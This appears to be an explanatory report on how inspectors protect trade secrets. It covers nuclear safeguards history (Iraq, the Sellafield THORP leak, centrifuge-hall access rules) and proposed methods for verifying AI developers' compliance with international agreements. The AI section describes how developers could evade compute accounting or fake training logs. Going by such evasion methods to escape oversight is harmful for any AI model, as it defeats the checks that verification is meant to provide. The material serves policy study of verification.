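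After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. In seven inspections by the end of October 1991, its teams uncovered three secret programmes to enrich uranium, using electromagnets, gas centrifuges and a chemical method, and work on bomb design. By September 1994 inspectors had spent more than 2,500 man-days in Iraq and made 634 visits to 151 sites. French and other estimates suggested that an equivalent programme in an industrial country would have cost more than $10 billion. Rolf Ekeus, who led the United Nations commission on Iraq's weapons, thought that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within twelve to eighteen months. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers, who studied the captured documents in April 1992, thought Iraq had been at least three years from a usable weapon.

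All the weapon-usable material that Iraq had declared before the war was still there, and the hidden programmes had used none of it. The Karlsruhe scientists' plan to watch the material instead of searching for a secret weapons factory works only if the factory has to get its material from inspected plants. But Iraq had its own supply of uranium and was building its own means of enriching it.

Küntzel blames Bonn for this, arguing that West Germany had used the treaty negotiations to make nuclear exports as free as possible and the detection of military use as unlikely as possible, and that Iraq was the clearest proof of the result. The charge is fair on one point, because Bonn had insisted on limiting safeguards to nuclear material, and centrifuge parts contain no uranium. Fischer reports that Iraq had obtained components for a centrifuge plant mainly from Germany, and the model agreement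 did not require anyone to report such purchases to the IAEA.

The restriction to strategic points probably did less harm. The inspected reactors stood at one end of the large Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. An earth bank hid much of the rest, where Iraq did important parts of its weapons work. Inspectors allowed to visit every building might have found some of it. But Fischer doubted that more curious inspectors would have learned much more, and thought only a low flight over the site would have shown its extent. The older IAEA rules would not have helped either, because they did not cover undeclared plants.

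Other weaknesses had nothing to do with West Germany. Countries that exported uranium had persuaded the committee of 1970–71 to exempt uranium concentrate, the first product of a mine, from inspection, though states still had to report importing or exporting it. The IAEA also inspected Iraq less often than it could have. The agency sets its limits in effective kilograms, and the French fuel came to 12.3 × 0.93², or about 10.6, which allowed 50 man-days of inspection a year at the place where Iraq kept it. Fischer calculates that Iraq's total stock would have justified between four and twelve inspections a year. The agency made two, because it based the number on the material at each reactor instead of the total.

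That choice could have mattered a great deal. Documents revealed in 1995 that during the war Iraq had planned to seize its declared uranium just after an inspection, further enrich the Soviet-supplied part and build a single bomb. Fischer thought the plan implausible. Inspectors would have found the uranium missing at their next routine visit, but with two visits a year, that might have been almost six months later.

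The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used one to visit an undeclared place. It would have needed a lead, and before 1991 governments were reluctant to share intelligence with an international organisation. The United States then did so in Iraq, telling the inspectors where to look.

### A leak that the accounts were slow to show

The THORP plant at Sellafield in north-west England dissolved spent reactor fuel in acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 a camera showed that about 83,000 litres of the solution had leaked onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The leaked solution contained about 22 tonnes of uranium and plutonium, including about 160 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 25 Nagasaki bombs. The leak had probably begun by the summer of 2004 and grew much worse in January 2005.

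Nobody had stolen anything, and the cell's steel lining held the liquid until the operator could pump it back. But for safeguards purposes, a leak looks the same as a theft until somebody finds the material. The IAEA usually aims to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium from spent fuel within three months.

The broken pipe fed one of the tanks in which the plant measured the plutonium in its incoming solution. The tank hung freely so that the operator could weigh it, and its movement had gradually cracked the pipe.

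The break's location also made the leak harder to detect from the accounts. It was before the entrance tank, on the stretch that Hagen and colleagues had wanted to cover with extra instruments at Karlsruhe. Liquid that escapes there never enters the material balance for the chemical process, so that balance can close despite the leak. The shortfall appears only when someone compares the plutonium measured in the tank with the amount expected from the reactor's records.

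That comparison is rough. THORP's owners had planned to reprocess 7,000 tonnes of fuel in ten years, or 700 tonnes a year. If that fuel had the same proportion of plutonium as the leaked solution, about 5,100 kilograms of plutonium would enter the plant annually. If the reactor figures were wrong by 1 per cent in the same direction all year, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect a missing 160 kilograms 93 per cent of the time. If they were wrong by 2 per cent, the test would detect the loss less than half the time. Checking smaller batches of fuel would work better, provided that somebody acted on the results.

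At THORP, a discrepancy in the accounts did eventually lead to the camera inspection. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the operator's staff had missed earlier signs, including samples from the floor of the cell and instruments that were not working properly. In February 2006 Euratom, whose inspectors were responsible for safeguards at the plant, gave the operator a formal warning over its accounting and reporting. A court fined the operator £500,000 that October.

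West Germany's limits did not cause any of this. Britain had nuclear weapons, so the IAEA's role there depended on which plants it picked from a British list. More access for inspectors would not have helped either, since radiation kept everyone out of the cell. The operator had its own staff, instruments and cameras on site and still took months to find the leak. THORP does count against the Karlsruhe scientists' hope that good measurements at a few points could largely replace people. The measurements contained evidence of the leak, but for months the people who received them did not follow it up.

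### The Additional Protocol

In July 1991 Blix told the IAEA's Board that to find a hidden programme like Iraq's, the agency needed information about suspect sites (including from governments' satellites), an unequivocal right to visit those sites at short notice, and the Security Council's support if a state refused. The IAEA worked on the first two in a reform project called Programme 93+2, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement.

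The 13 EU countries without nuclear weapons negotiated a single Additional Protocol with Euratom and the IAEA between December 1997 and May 1998, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. It did not take effect until 30 April 2004. The European Union's *Additional Protocol* (1999) overrides the 1973 agreement wherever the two conflict, and so overrides some of the terms Bonn had won.

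Its main purpose is to let the IAEA judge whether a state has declared everything, where the older agreement mostly let it judge whether the declared material was still there. Much of it answers a particular failure in Iraq:

- States must report their uranium mines and their larger stocks of uranium concentrate, which the 1971 rules had left outside inspection.
- They must report exports of listed nuclear equipment, the making of certain nuclear equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. All of this had fallen outside safeguards that covered only material.
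- They must describe every building on a nuclear site and supply a map. Inspectors can ask to see any place on the site, with two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection and 24 hours' notice otherwise.
- Inspectors can take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, which can contain traces of enriched uranium or plutonium long after the work has stopped.

An inspector at a site like Tuwaitha could therefore ask to see behind the earth bank on the day of a routine visit. Finding a plant elsewhere in the country is harder. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at any location it names, but a state that says it cannot give access there need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means. The agency also has to learn which location to name, so Blix's first condition still depends largely on open sources, satellite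 pictures and what governments choose to pass on. His third condition depends on the Security Council, and the protocol could not change that.

The protocol also keeps some of the 1971 limits on inspections. The IAEA may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It has to give its reasons for a visit in writing. A state can ask for managed access, a visit arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing sensitive items. Euratom can still reject individual inspectors.

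In return for a wider view of a country, the IAEA could relax its routine checks on declared material. Andris Piebalgs, then the EU's energy commissioner, said that member states without nuclear weapons would get "less prescriptive, more customised" checks once the agency was confident enough that their programmes were peaceful (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal*). German operators would see inspectors less often than under the joint teams, but they could no longer be sure which buildings the inspectors would ask to enter.

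## How have trade secrets been protected inside inspected plants?

Governments and companies have protected trade secrets mainly by controlling who inspects a plant, where the inspectors walk and which documents leave the site. This was hardest in gas-centrifuge enrichment plants, where the shape and arrangement of the machines are secret. In 1983 six governments, the IAEA and Euratom agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a few times a year, at two hours' notice. No IAEA or Euratom inspector is publicly known to have passed on an industrial secret. European centrifuge designs had reached Pakistan by 1983, but through an employee of a Dutch contractor.

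### Why inspectors had to enter the hall

A gas centrifuge is a hollow upright cylinder that spins rapidly inside an airless casing. Whitaker (1990), in *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a manual for new IAEA inspectors, explains that the spinning forces the heavier uranium-238 molecules towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine handles little gas and enriches it only slightly, so a plant connects many machines in parallel to form a stage, and many stages in series to form a cascade. In one of Whitaker's examples, about ten stages turn natural uranium into reactor fuel containing 3 per cent uranium-235.

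A rival engineer could learn a good deal about how well the machines perform from their size, number and spacing. The same information would help a government build its own enrichment plant for weapons, so states had a security reason as well as a commercial one to keep it secret.

The way pipes connect the cascades determines what a plant can make. A cascade that raises natural uranium to 3 per cent multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 4.3. If the operator feeds its product into a second identical cascade, the enrichment rises to about 12 per cent. A third cascade brings it to 37 per cent, a fourth to 71 and a fifth to more than 90, which is weapons-grade. Once the operator has rearranged the pipes, the first highly enriched gas can emerge in less than a day.

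The IAEA aims to detect the production of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more) within a month. A plant with an annual capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work, a measure of enrichment effort, could make that much uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment in about two days. If it used only a fifteenth of its machines, it would need a month.

Checks outside the hall could miss this. The operator would need about six tonnes of natural uranium. If he never declared it and took the product out through a connection that was not on the drawings, all the declared cylinders would still match the books. So somebody had to check inside the hall that the pipes ran as declared and carried no highly enriched uranium.

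The enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors inside, a former IAEA official recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory. The plant belonged to Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Inspectors could go round the outside, but he says this gave no assurance that nobody had diverted material or enriched it beyond the declared level.

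### Six governments and two inspectorates

In 1972 an IAEA working group looked for checks that inspectors could make from the edge of an enrichment plant, without entering the centrifuge area. In 1980 the IAEA still had no experience of safeguarding such plants and no definitive procedures for them. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, says disputes among governments and inspectorates, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach by more than a decade.

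The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980. Its members were the IAEA, Euratom and six countries with centrifuge technology: the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands.

The American contribution included a study of the centrifuge plant then under construction at Portsmouth, Ohio, which IAEA inspectors visited a few years later. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and working methods and reduced them to ten strategies, ranging from regular visits to the hall floor to almost no entry at all. Frequent access to the floor would have given inspectors most of the information they needed but also exposed the most technology.

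Several of the alternatives kept inspectors away from the machines. The IAEA could put radiation detectors on the roof, look through openings in the wall or mount instruments on the overhead crane. Plant staff could carry sealed instruments round the hall while the inspector waited outside. Gordon and colleagues doubted this last method would work, because the inspector would need proof that the staff had measured the right pipe in the right place. They rejected a similar idea, having an employee carry a camera to places the inspector chose, because the employee could misrepresent what he was filming.

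Some of the large pipes that collected gas from the cascades ran through service areas at the ends of the building. Even if inspectors had access only to those areas, the operator would have needed a long, high wall to block their view of the centrifuges.

According to Walker, the European partners had great difficulty forming a common position during the project's first year. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would settle the inspection rules for Almelo with the IAEA on their own. The Dutch had made a similar threat during the 1967 treaty talks. Walker concludes that the partnership probably delayed an agreement for Almelo, but he thinks its value in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, together with the access rules the project produced, outweighed the delay.

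The project finished in early 1983. Menzel, who had led the American delegation, reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* its conclusion that "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the centrifuge halls offered the best solution. The operator would admit inspectors to a hall within two hours of a request, either during an announced inspection or on a surprise visit. In plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work, the members expected 4 to 12 such visits a year, plus 12 to 15 inspections a year outside the halls to check the cylinders and the books.

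According to the conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, the members wanted the approach to apply equally to every country with the technology. Britain and the United States, which had nuclear weapons, promised to adopt it too. West Germany had wanted this kind of equality since 1967.

The governments agreed on the visits but not on their legal purpose. The United States thought safeguards under the treaty should also be used to look for undeclared material and activities, while West Germany and Japan disagreed. Both sides could accept the visits because an inspector checking declared pipes would also notice undeclared ones.

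### How much a few visits can catch

*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) calculates the chance that a random inspection coincides with a violation. It uses the formula for random checks on a store of containers, replacing the share of false containers with the share of the year that the violation lasts, and the number of containers checked with the number of visits.

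If an operator made highly enriched uranium for 30 days, twelve visits would have a 64 per cent chance of catching him doing it, and four visits a 29 per cent chance. If he used the whole plant and finished in two days, even twelve visits would have only a 6 per cent chance.

The visits are more useful than these figures suggest, because an inspector can also find evidence before and after a violation. The operator would have to rearrange the pipes beforehand and restore them afterward, and might be unable to hide that work in two hours. Since the 1990s, dust samples have also helped inspectors find such evidence.

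The 1983 approach had a larger gap. An operator could secretly feed extra natural uranium into the plant and make more reactor-grade uranium than he declared, without changing any pipes. He could then enrich the surplus further at a hidden site, with most of the enrichment work already done. Boyer and colleagues report that the project did not address undeclared feed and the IAEA only began to deal with it seriously in 2005.

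One proposal shifted more of the checking away from the centrifuges. Whenever the operator connected or disconnected a cylinder, he would enter its details in a tamper-resistant computer known as a mailbox. Inspectors would arrive at random times and compare the entries with the cylinders, and cameras would show whether anyone had removed a cylinder after hearing that inspectors were coming. In the proposal's example, an operator who had understated his plant's capacity by 20 per cent would need 19 days to make a significant surplus. Thirteen random inspections a year would give inspectors about an even chance of finding the extra cylinders. Inspectors would do this work where cylinders enter and leave the process, so they would not need to see more of the centrifuges.

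### What inspectors see and measure

The IAEA's 2019 guide for companies that design and run enrichment plants, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, sorts the activities in a centrifuge hall into those inspectors carry out, those they may watch and those the operator should conceal. Inspectors look for places where somebody could feed in or draw off gas without declaring it, pipes that leave the hall but don't appear in the design documents, and changes to the pipes between machines.

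Operators can set a fixed route for inspectors that gives a clear view of the pipes but keeps sensitive equipment out of sight. They may curtain off or cover equipment only if keeping inspectors away from that spot would not protect the secret well enough. The IAEA has good reason to be strict about curtains and covers, since one that hides a machine's shape could also hide an extra pipe.

In the cascade hall, inspectors mainly test the gas in the pipe that carries enriched uranium away from a cascade. An instrument outside the pipe measures radiation to show whether the uranium is below 20 per cent enrichment. Inspectors need only that yes-or-no result, so they do not have to know how fast the machines spin or how much gas they process. But they must be able to follow the pipe by eye from the instrument back to the cascade, or the operator could show them a harmless pipe and send the weapon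 material through another.

Inspectors can use a portable instrument or fix one permanently to the pipe. A permanent monitor means fewer visits to the hall, but it has to suit the plant. The Urenco plant at Capenhurst in England had removed its monitors and was waiting for a replacement when the IAEA wrote its guide. At some plants the agency can also take gas samples directly from a cascade.

The 1971 model agreement allows the most sensitive drawings to stay at the plant. The guide suggests storing them in a room or cabinet controlled by the state or the operator and sealed by both the IAEA and the state. Neither side can open it without the other noticing, so the inspector knows that nobody has replaced the drawings since the last visit, and the operator knows that nobody has secretly read them.

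### Refusals, managed access and penalties

Under the European Union's Additional Protocol, Euratom can still refuse an inspector. The IAEA gives notice of each new inspector, and Euratom has three months to object, after which silence counts as acceptance. This right gives little protection against an inspector who cannot keep a secret, since Euratom cannot judge that from a nationality and a list of qualifications.

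West Germany's January 1980 law implementing the 1973 agreement gave companies a further protection by letting operators refuse a particular check if it endangered confidential information. The company usually knew better than any official what a competitor would find useful, and it could object before the inspector had seen anything. But the law could not reduce West Germany's obligations to the IAEA under the agreement. If a company refused a check that the agency was entitled to make, the government had to help find another way to answer the same question or risk a dispute with the agency.

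Managed access under the Additional Protocol is a similar compromise for visits that go beyond routine inspection. A state can request it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security rules, or to prevent the spread of information that would help others make weapons. It can tell the IAEA in advance which parts of a site may need managed access. In a building with secret equipment, it might agree on a route with the agency, cover a machine or switch off a screen. These arrangements must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

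The protocol also covers information after it has left the plant. Arrangements for sending data from cameras and instruments to the IAEA must take account of commercial secrets. The agency must maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure, including rules for handling confidential information, conditions in staff contracts and procedures for dealing with suspected breaches. Its Board of Governors approves and periodically reviews the regime.

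The IAEA can discipline or dismiss an employee who leaks, but it cannot put him on trial. Its officials have immunity for what they do on duty, so a national court could try one for a leak only if the director general waived that immunity. Dismissal would not deter an inspector who had already left for a job in industry.

Euratom's founding treaty is stricter about classified information. Euratom officials must keep such information secret even after they leave their posts, and each member state must treat a breach as an offence under its own security or secrecy laws. A member state must also prosecute offenders within its jurisdiction if another member state or the European Commission asks it to. A West German company therefore had a better legal remedy against a Euratom inspector than against an IAEA inspector, at least where its secrets were officially classified.

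### Did inspectors pass on secrets?

There is no publicly known case of an IAEA or Euratom inspector committing the industrial espionage that West Germans had feared in 1967. West German executives who met in 1978 to discuss the inspectorates had good reason to complain of any leaks, but the criticism of Euratom that Küntzel quotes from their meeting was about burden and cost.

The known accusations against the IAEA concern information other than trade secrets. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from the Iranian state news agency IRNA, reports Tehran's claim that leaks from the agency helped somebody to sabotage inspected plants. *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei complained in November 2026 that IAEA reports had repeatedly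 reached Western media before their release. Iran is in open conflict with the agency, and its claims are not proof. Inspectors are also not the only possible source of a leaked report, since the IAEA circulates its reports to member governments.

The evidence of spying by inspectors is better in Iraq, though it does not involve IAEA staff. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence agents had worked under cover on the inspection teams of the United Nations commission disarming Iraq. The agents were interested in Iraq's weapons and security services, and Iraq, unlike West Germany, had no right to reject inspectors. But the case confirms that a government may use an inspectorate for espionage if it can place its own people there.

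The lack of known industrial cases may mean that the protections worked. It may also mean that there was little to steal, since most inspections took place at reactors and storage sites, where inspectors mainly count and check items. Leaks may also have gone unnoticed, and a company that discovered one might prefer not to disclose it.

The theft of the European centrifuge designs shows that at least some plants held secrets worth stealing. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, a Dutch contractor to Urenco. *Part 1* (2021), the first in a series of archive-based articles on Khan, summarises a British government file on the case. Because of a misunderstanding about his security clearance, he received secret papers. He spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge, the kind of technology that Bonn had wanted to keep from inspectors. He also had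 access to the production area, where people saw him with a writing pad. His employer let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation.

Under Urenco's rules, the three partner countries had to approve any outsider who worked on the project, but a security officer never told their joint commission about Khan. The Dutch removed him from centrifuge work in 1975, after suspicions arose. It later emerged that he had asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. From Pakistan he kept asking Urenco's staff and suppliers for information, and Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes that were probably for centrifuges. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. The article relies on a single file, which records the British view and Khan's denial that he sent the documents to Pakistan.

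The file also suggests how long a leak can go unnoticed. Khan could keep travelling to the Netherlands after he left FDO because the authorities did not understand how serious the theft was until 1979, four years after they began to suspect him. They might have taken longer to notice a leak by an inspector nobody suspected.

IAEA inspectors could not have prevented Khan's theft of the centrifuge designs, because inspections under the 1973 agreement started only in 1977. Better inspection rules would not have prevented it either, because Khan got the designs through his job. He had the documents on his desk for 16 days and could take his work home. An inspector who enters a centrifuge hall under the 1983 approach, by contrast, follows an agreed route and can expect the most sensitive drawings to be under seal.

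## How could AI inspectors check a developer without taking its secrets?

An inspector could count a developer's chips, recompute random pieces of its training runs on a computer that both sides guard, and test its models inside locked hardware that releases only the scores. Each method would reveal much less than reading the company's files. But most need years more work before they could withstand a government determined to cheat, and as of early December 2026 no international agreement provides for inspecting AI developers.

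### Where inspection stands

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government's statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions inspections. In late November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

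The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. The plan had no deadlines until December, when the companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

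Illinois law goes further, requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets thresholds for the amount of computing used in training, and the European Commission can change these thresholds without full approval from the European Parliament.

An auditor who works for the company is bound by contract, and the company can sue him if he reveals its secrets. That protects the secrets well, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust his findings. An international inspector would need evidence that he could check for himself.

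### What each rule would make an inspector look at

How much an inspector has to see depends on the rule he is checking.

| Rule | What the inspector must establish | Secrets he comes close to |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on compute for each training run | How many chips there are, and how many operations each run used | The design of the chip cluster, and the size and timing of new models |
| No large training runs at a data centre | Whether its chips are training a model or answering customers | Cluster design and customers' information |
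| A ban on certain kinds of training | Which code and data the developer used | Training methods and data |
| A limit on capability, or tests before release | How well the model performs, and whether it is the model in use | The model weights |

An inspector must also establish that nothing is missing from what the developer declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into accounting for all the computing at known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one.

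A cap on compute requires the least disclosure from a developer. Engineers measure compute in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) reports that proposals often mention a first ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and a size threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second for data centres. A data centre of that size, running at full speed, would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours. An inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run, so the checks would have to work between visits.

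The cap also goes out of date as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A cap of 10²⁶ would have allowed most of them, including some of the most capable models of the year.

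Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the cap whenever a model reaches a given standard with less computing than its predecessors. To do that promptly, the experts would need test scores for unreleased models, so the rule would require testing as well as counting operations.

### What a developer has to hide

The weights are a developer's most valuable secret because anyone who copies them has the model without repeating the training, whereas a rival who photographed a centrifuge would still have to build one. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

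An inspector could memorize a developer's training methods, including the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the tricks that save computing. A curve showing how a model's prediction errors fell over time also reveals how good the developer's data and methods are, so the leading companies treated such curves as highly sensitive until November 2026.

The training data may include private or licensed material, and competitors could use a list of it to decide what to buy. The design of a chip cluster, especially the connections between its chips, affects how fast and cheaply a developer can train models. Customers' questions and documents pass through the same data centres, and the customers have not agreed to let an inspector read them.

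### Counting chips

Inspectors could start immediately by visiting each declared data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. The method needs almost no new technology. Its main drawback is that inspectors must enter the building and will learn how much computing power the company has.

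A chip could instead report its own location. Servers around the world would send it a signal and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The inspector learns roughly where the chip is and nothing about what it does. But each chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

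Neither method can find undeclared chips. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, or use sales records to trace where existing ones went.

### Accounting for the hours

Once an inspector knows how many chips a developer has, he can ask how they were used. The developer logs every job and the chip-hours it took, and the inspector checks that the chip-hours missing from the log are too few for a forbidden run.

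Small gaps in the log matter in a large data centre. Suppose the centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the log accounts for 95 per cent of their time. The remaining time is equivalent to 5,000 chips working full time, which would perform 10²⁵ operations in 23 days. If the log accounted for 99 per cent, reaching the same total would take about four months.

Power meters could test the log, since a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. The readings would show little about the work itself, but a developer could hide other work by exaggerating how long a declared job took. If a job could run at 40 per cent of the chips' top speed and the developer claims that it managed only 30, a quarter of the declared hours are free for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore list finding the best achievable speed of each kind of job among the unsolved research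 problems. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training. Inspectors could recognise the patterns in power use more easily if they first saw some of the code, which the developer wants to keep secret.

### Recomputing part of a training run

The inspector can also test whether a declared run happened as described. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model's weights at regular intervals. It computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each snapshot and of the code and data, and gives the inspector only the fingerprints. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the weights. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer cannot swap in a different snapshot later.

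The inspector then randomly picks some of the stretches between snapshots. For each one, the developer loads the starting snapshot, code and data into a computer that both sides trust. The computer repeats the training and checks whether it produces the next snapshot. The inspector learns only whether the results match.

If a tenth of the records are false, 22 checks are 90 per cent likely to find one, the same odds as in checking containers in a store. In a run divided into 1,000 stretches, those checks would repeat 2.2 per cent of the original computing. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, this would take a trusted computer with 1,000 chips about 25 days.

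Catching a smaller fraud takes more checking. If one record in a hundred is false, the inspector needs about 200 checks for the same chance of catching the fraud, which means repeating a fifth of the run. If the run were divided into 10,000 shorter stretches, about 230 checks would be enough, or 2.3 per cent of the run, but the developer would have to keep ten times as many snapshots. At two terabytes each, that is 20 petabytes instead of two, and real snapshots are larger because they include other data needed to resume training.

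The trusted computer is the hard part. It would hold the weights, code and data together, so a single breach could expose all three. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically guard. Scher and Thiergart call trusted computing of this kind "a tall order".

Repeated calculations also do not match exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which thousands of processors add up their results. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a developer could try to use to hide cheating. Someone might also design code and data that pass the check while doing something other than what the developer declared. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

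### Watching or slowing the network

Chips that train a large model exchange data constantly. A device on the cables between them could copy this traffic and compare it with what the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could add such devices to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. The traffic also contains information about the model's weights, so the analysis would have to run on a trusted computer too.

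A simpler method is to limit data traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. Such a group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little data. If it served 10,000 people at once, each receiving 50 words or word fragments a second at four bytes apiece, it would send out two megabytes a second.

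Training across several groups requires sending far more data between them. In a basic method, the groups must exchange one correction for each weight at every step. For a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, that is two terabytes, which would take 11 or 12 days over a link of two megabytes a second, and a run needs many thousands of steps. A group could train alone, but at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip it would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

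This method protects secrets well because the inspector checks cables and needs no access to code or weights. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. But developers are learning to train with less communication. If they compressed the corrections a hundredfold and had a link ten times as fast, a step would take 17 minutes and 10,000 steps would take less than four months. Inspectors would have to set a tight limit and revise it as methods improved. The limit also would not stop a group from generating practice answers for training a model elsewhere, since those are text too.

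### Hardware that keeps secrets from both sides

Some AI chips can already run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program. For inspections, the program could record what the chip does and pass the record on for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any.

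It would also require the most trust in the chip's manufacturer. A government would rely on hardware that a rival country's company might have designed, and a hidden flaw could fool the inspectors or leak the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the physical layout of sample chips and comparing it with the published design, but they list this too as unsolved. Replacing chips found to be insecure could be very expensive.

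Another option is to put a separate secure processor beside each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips the chip connects to. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed such devices among the technologies that need substantial research.

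A processor that can disconnect chips could also be used to enforce an agreement, which makes it dangerous if one government controls it. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any disconnection.

### Testing a model behind closed doors

To check a rule about what a model can do, an inspector has to test the model itself. In the simplest arrangement, he sits in a room at the developer's offices, types questions into a computer with no outside connection, and leaves with notes that both sides have approved. This works with today's equipment, but he has to take the developer's word that he is testing the right model. The developer also sees his questions and could train its next model to pass the same test.

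Protected hardware addresses both problems. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the inspector loads encrypted questions. The chip runs only a program both have approved and releases only the score and a fingerprint of the weights, which the inspector compares with the fingerprint of the model customers use. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-funded government. They also found the science of testing immature, so even a secure test might fail to measure the danger the rule was meant to address.

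A zero-knowledge proof could do part of this without trusted hardware. The developer gives the inspector a fingerprint of the weights, then runs the model on an agreed test and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the answers. The inspector can verify the proof without receiving the weights.

Existing zero-knowledge proofs for AI hide a model's weights but not its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), because the inspector needs a description of the calculation to check the proof. Many developers keep the architecture secret too. Producing the proof also takes far more computing than running the model, which makes the method impractical for a whole training run. The proof covers only the model the developer submits, so the inspector would still need to account for the chips to know that there were no other models.

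### Asking people

Inspectors can learn what a company is doing from its employees, without any sensors. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to detect violations. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence depend on people, while the other three use devices on the chips, the network and the power supply. The methods that depend on people need the least new technology, but their success depends on how many people a violation involves, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

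Interviews can expose any secret an employee knows, so an agreement would have to limit the questions to whether the developer is following the rules. Whistleblowers would need a private channel with the same limit, and protection from their own governments as well as their employers. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent, but that evidence is difficult to show to third parties, and a developer would have good reason to suspect that the agencies also wanted its secrets.

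Combining methods helps if they have different weaknesses. If each method had an even chance of revealing a violation and they failed independently, a cheat would escape three methods one time in eight and six methods one time in 64. Baker and colleagues think that each of the six methods could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that a cheat could probably get around the three technical ones until research advances much further.

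In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart argue, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, for example by visiting data centres. If an agreement were signed before the technology was ready, developers would therefore have to reveal more than they would under a later one, or the checks would have to be weaker.

### The dispute over perplexity

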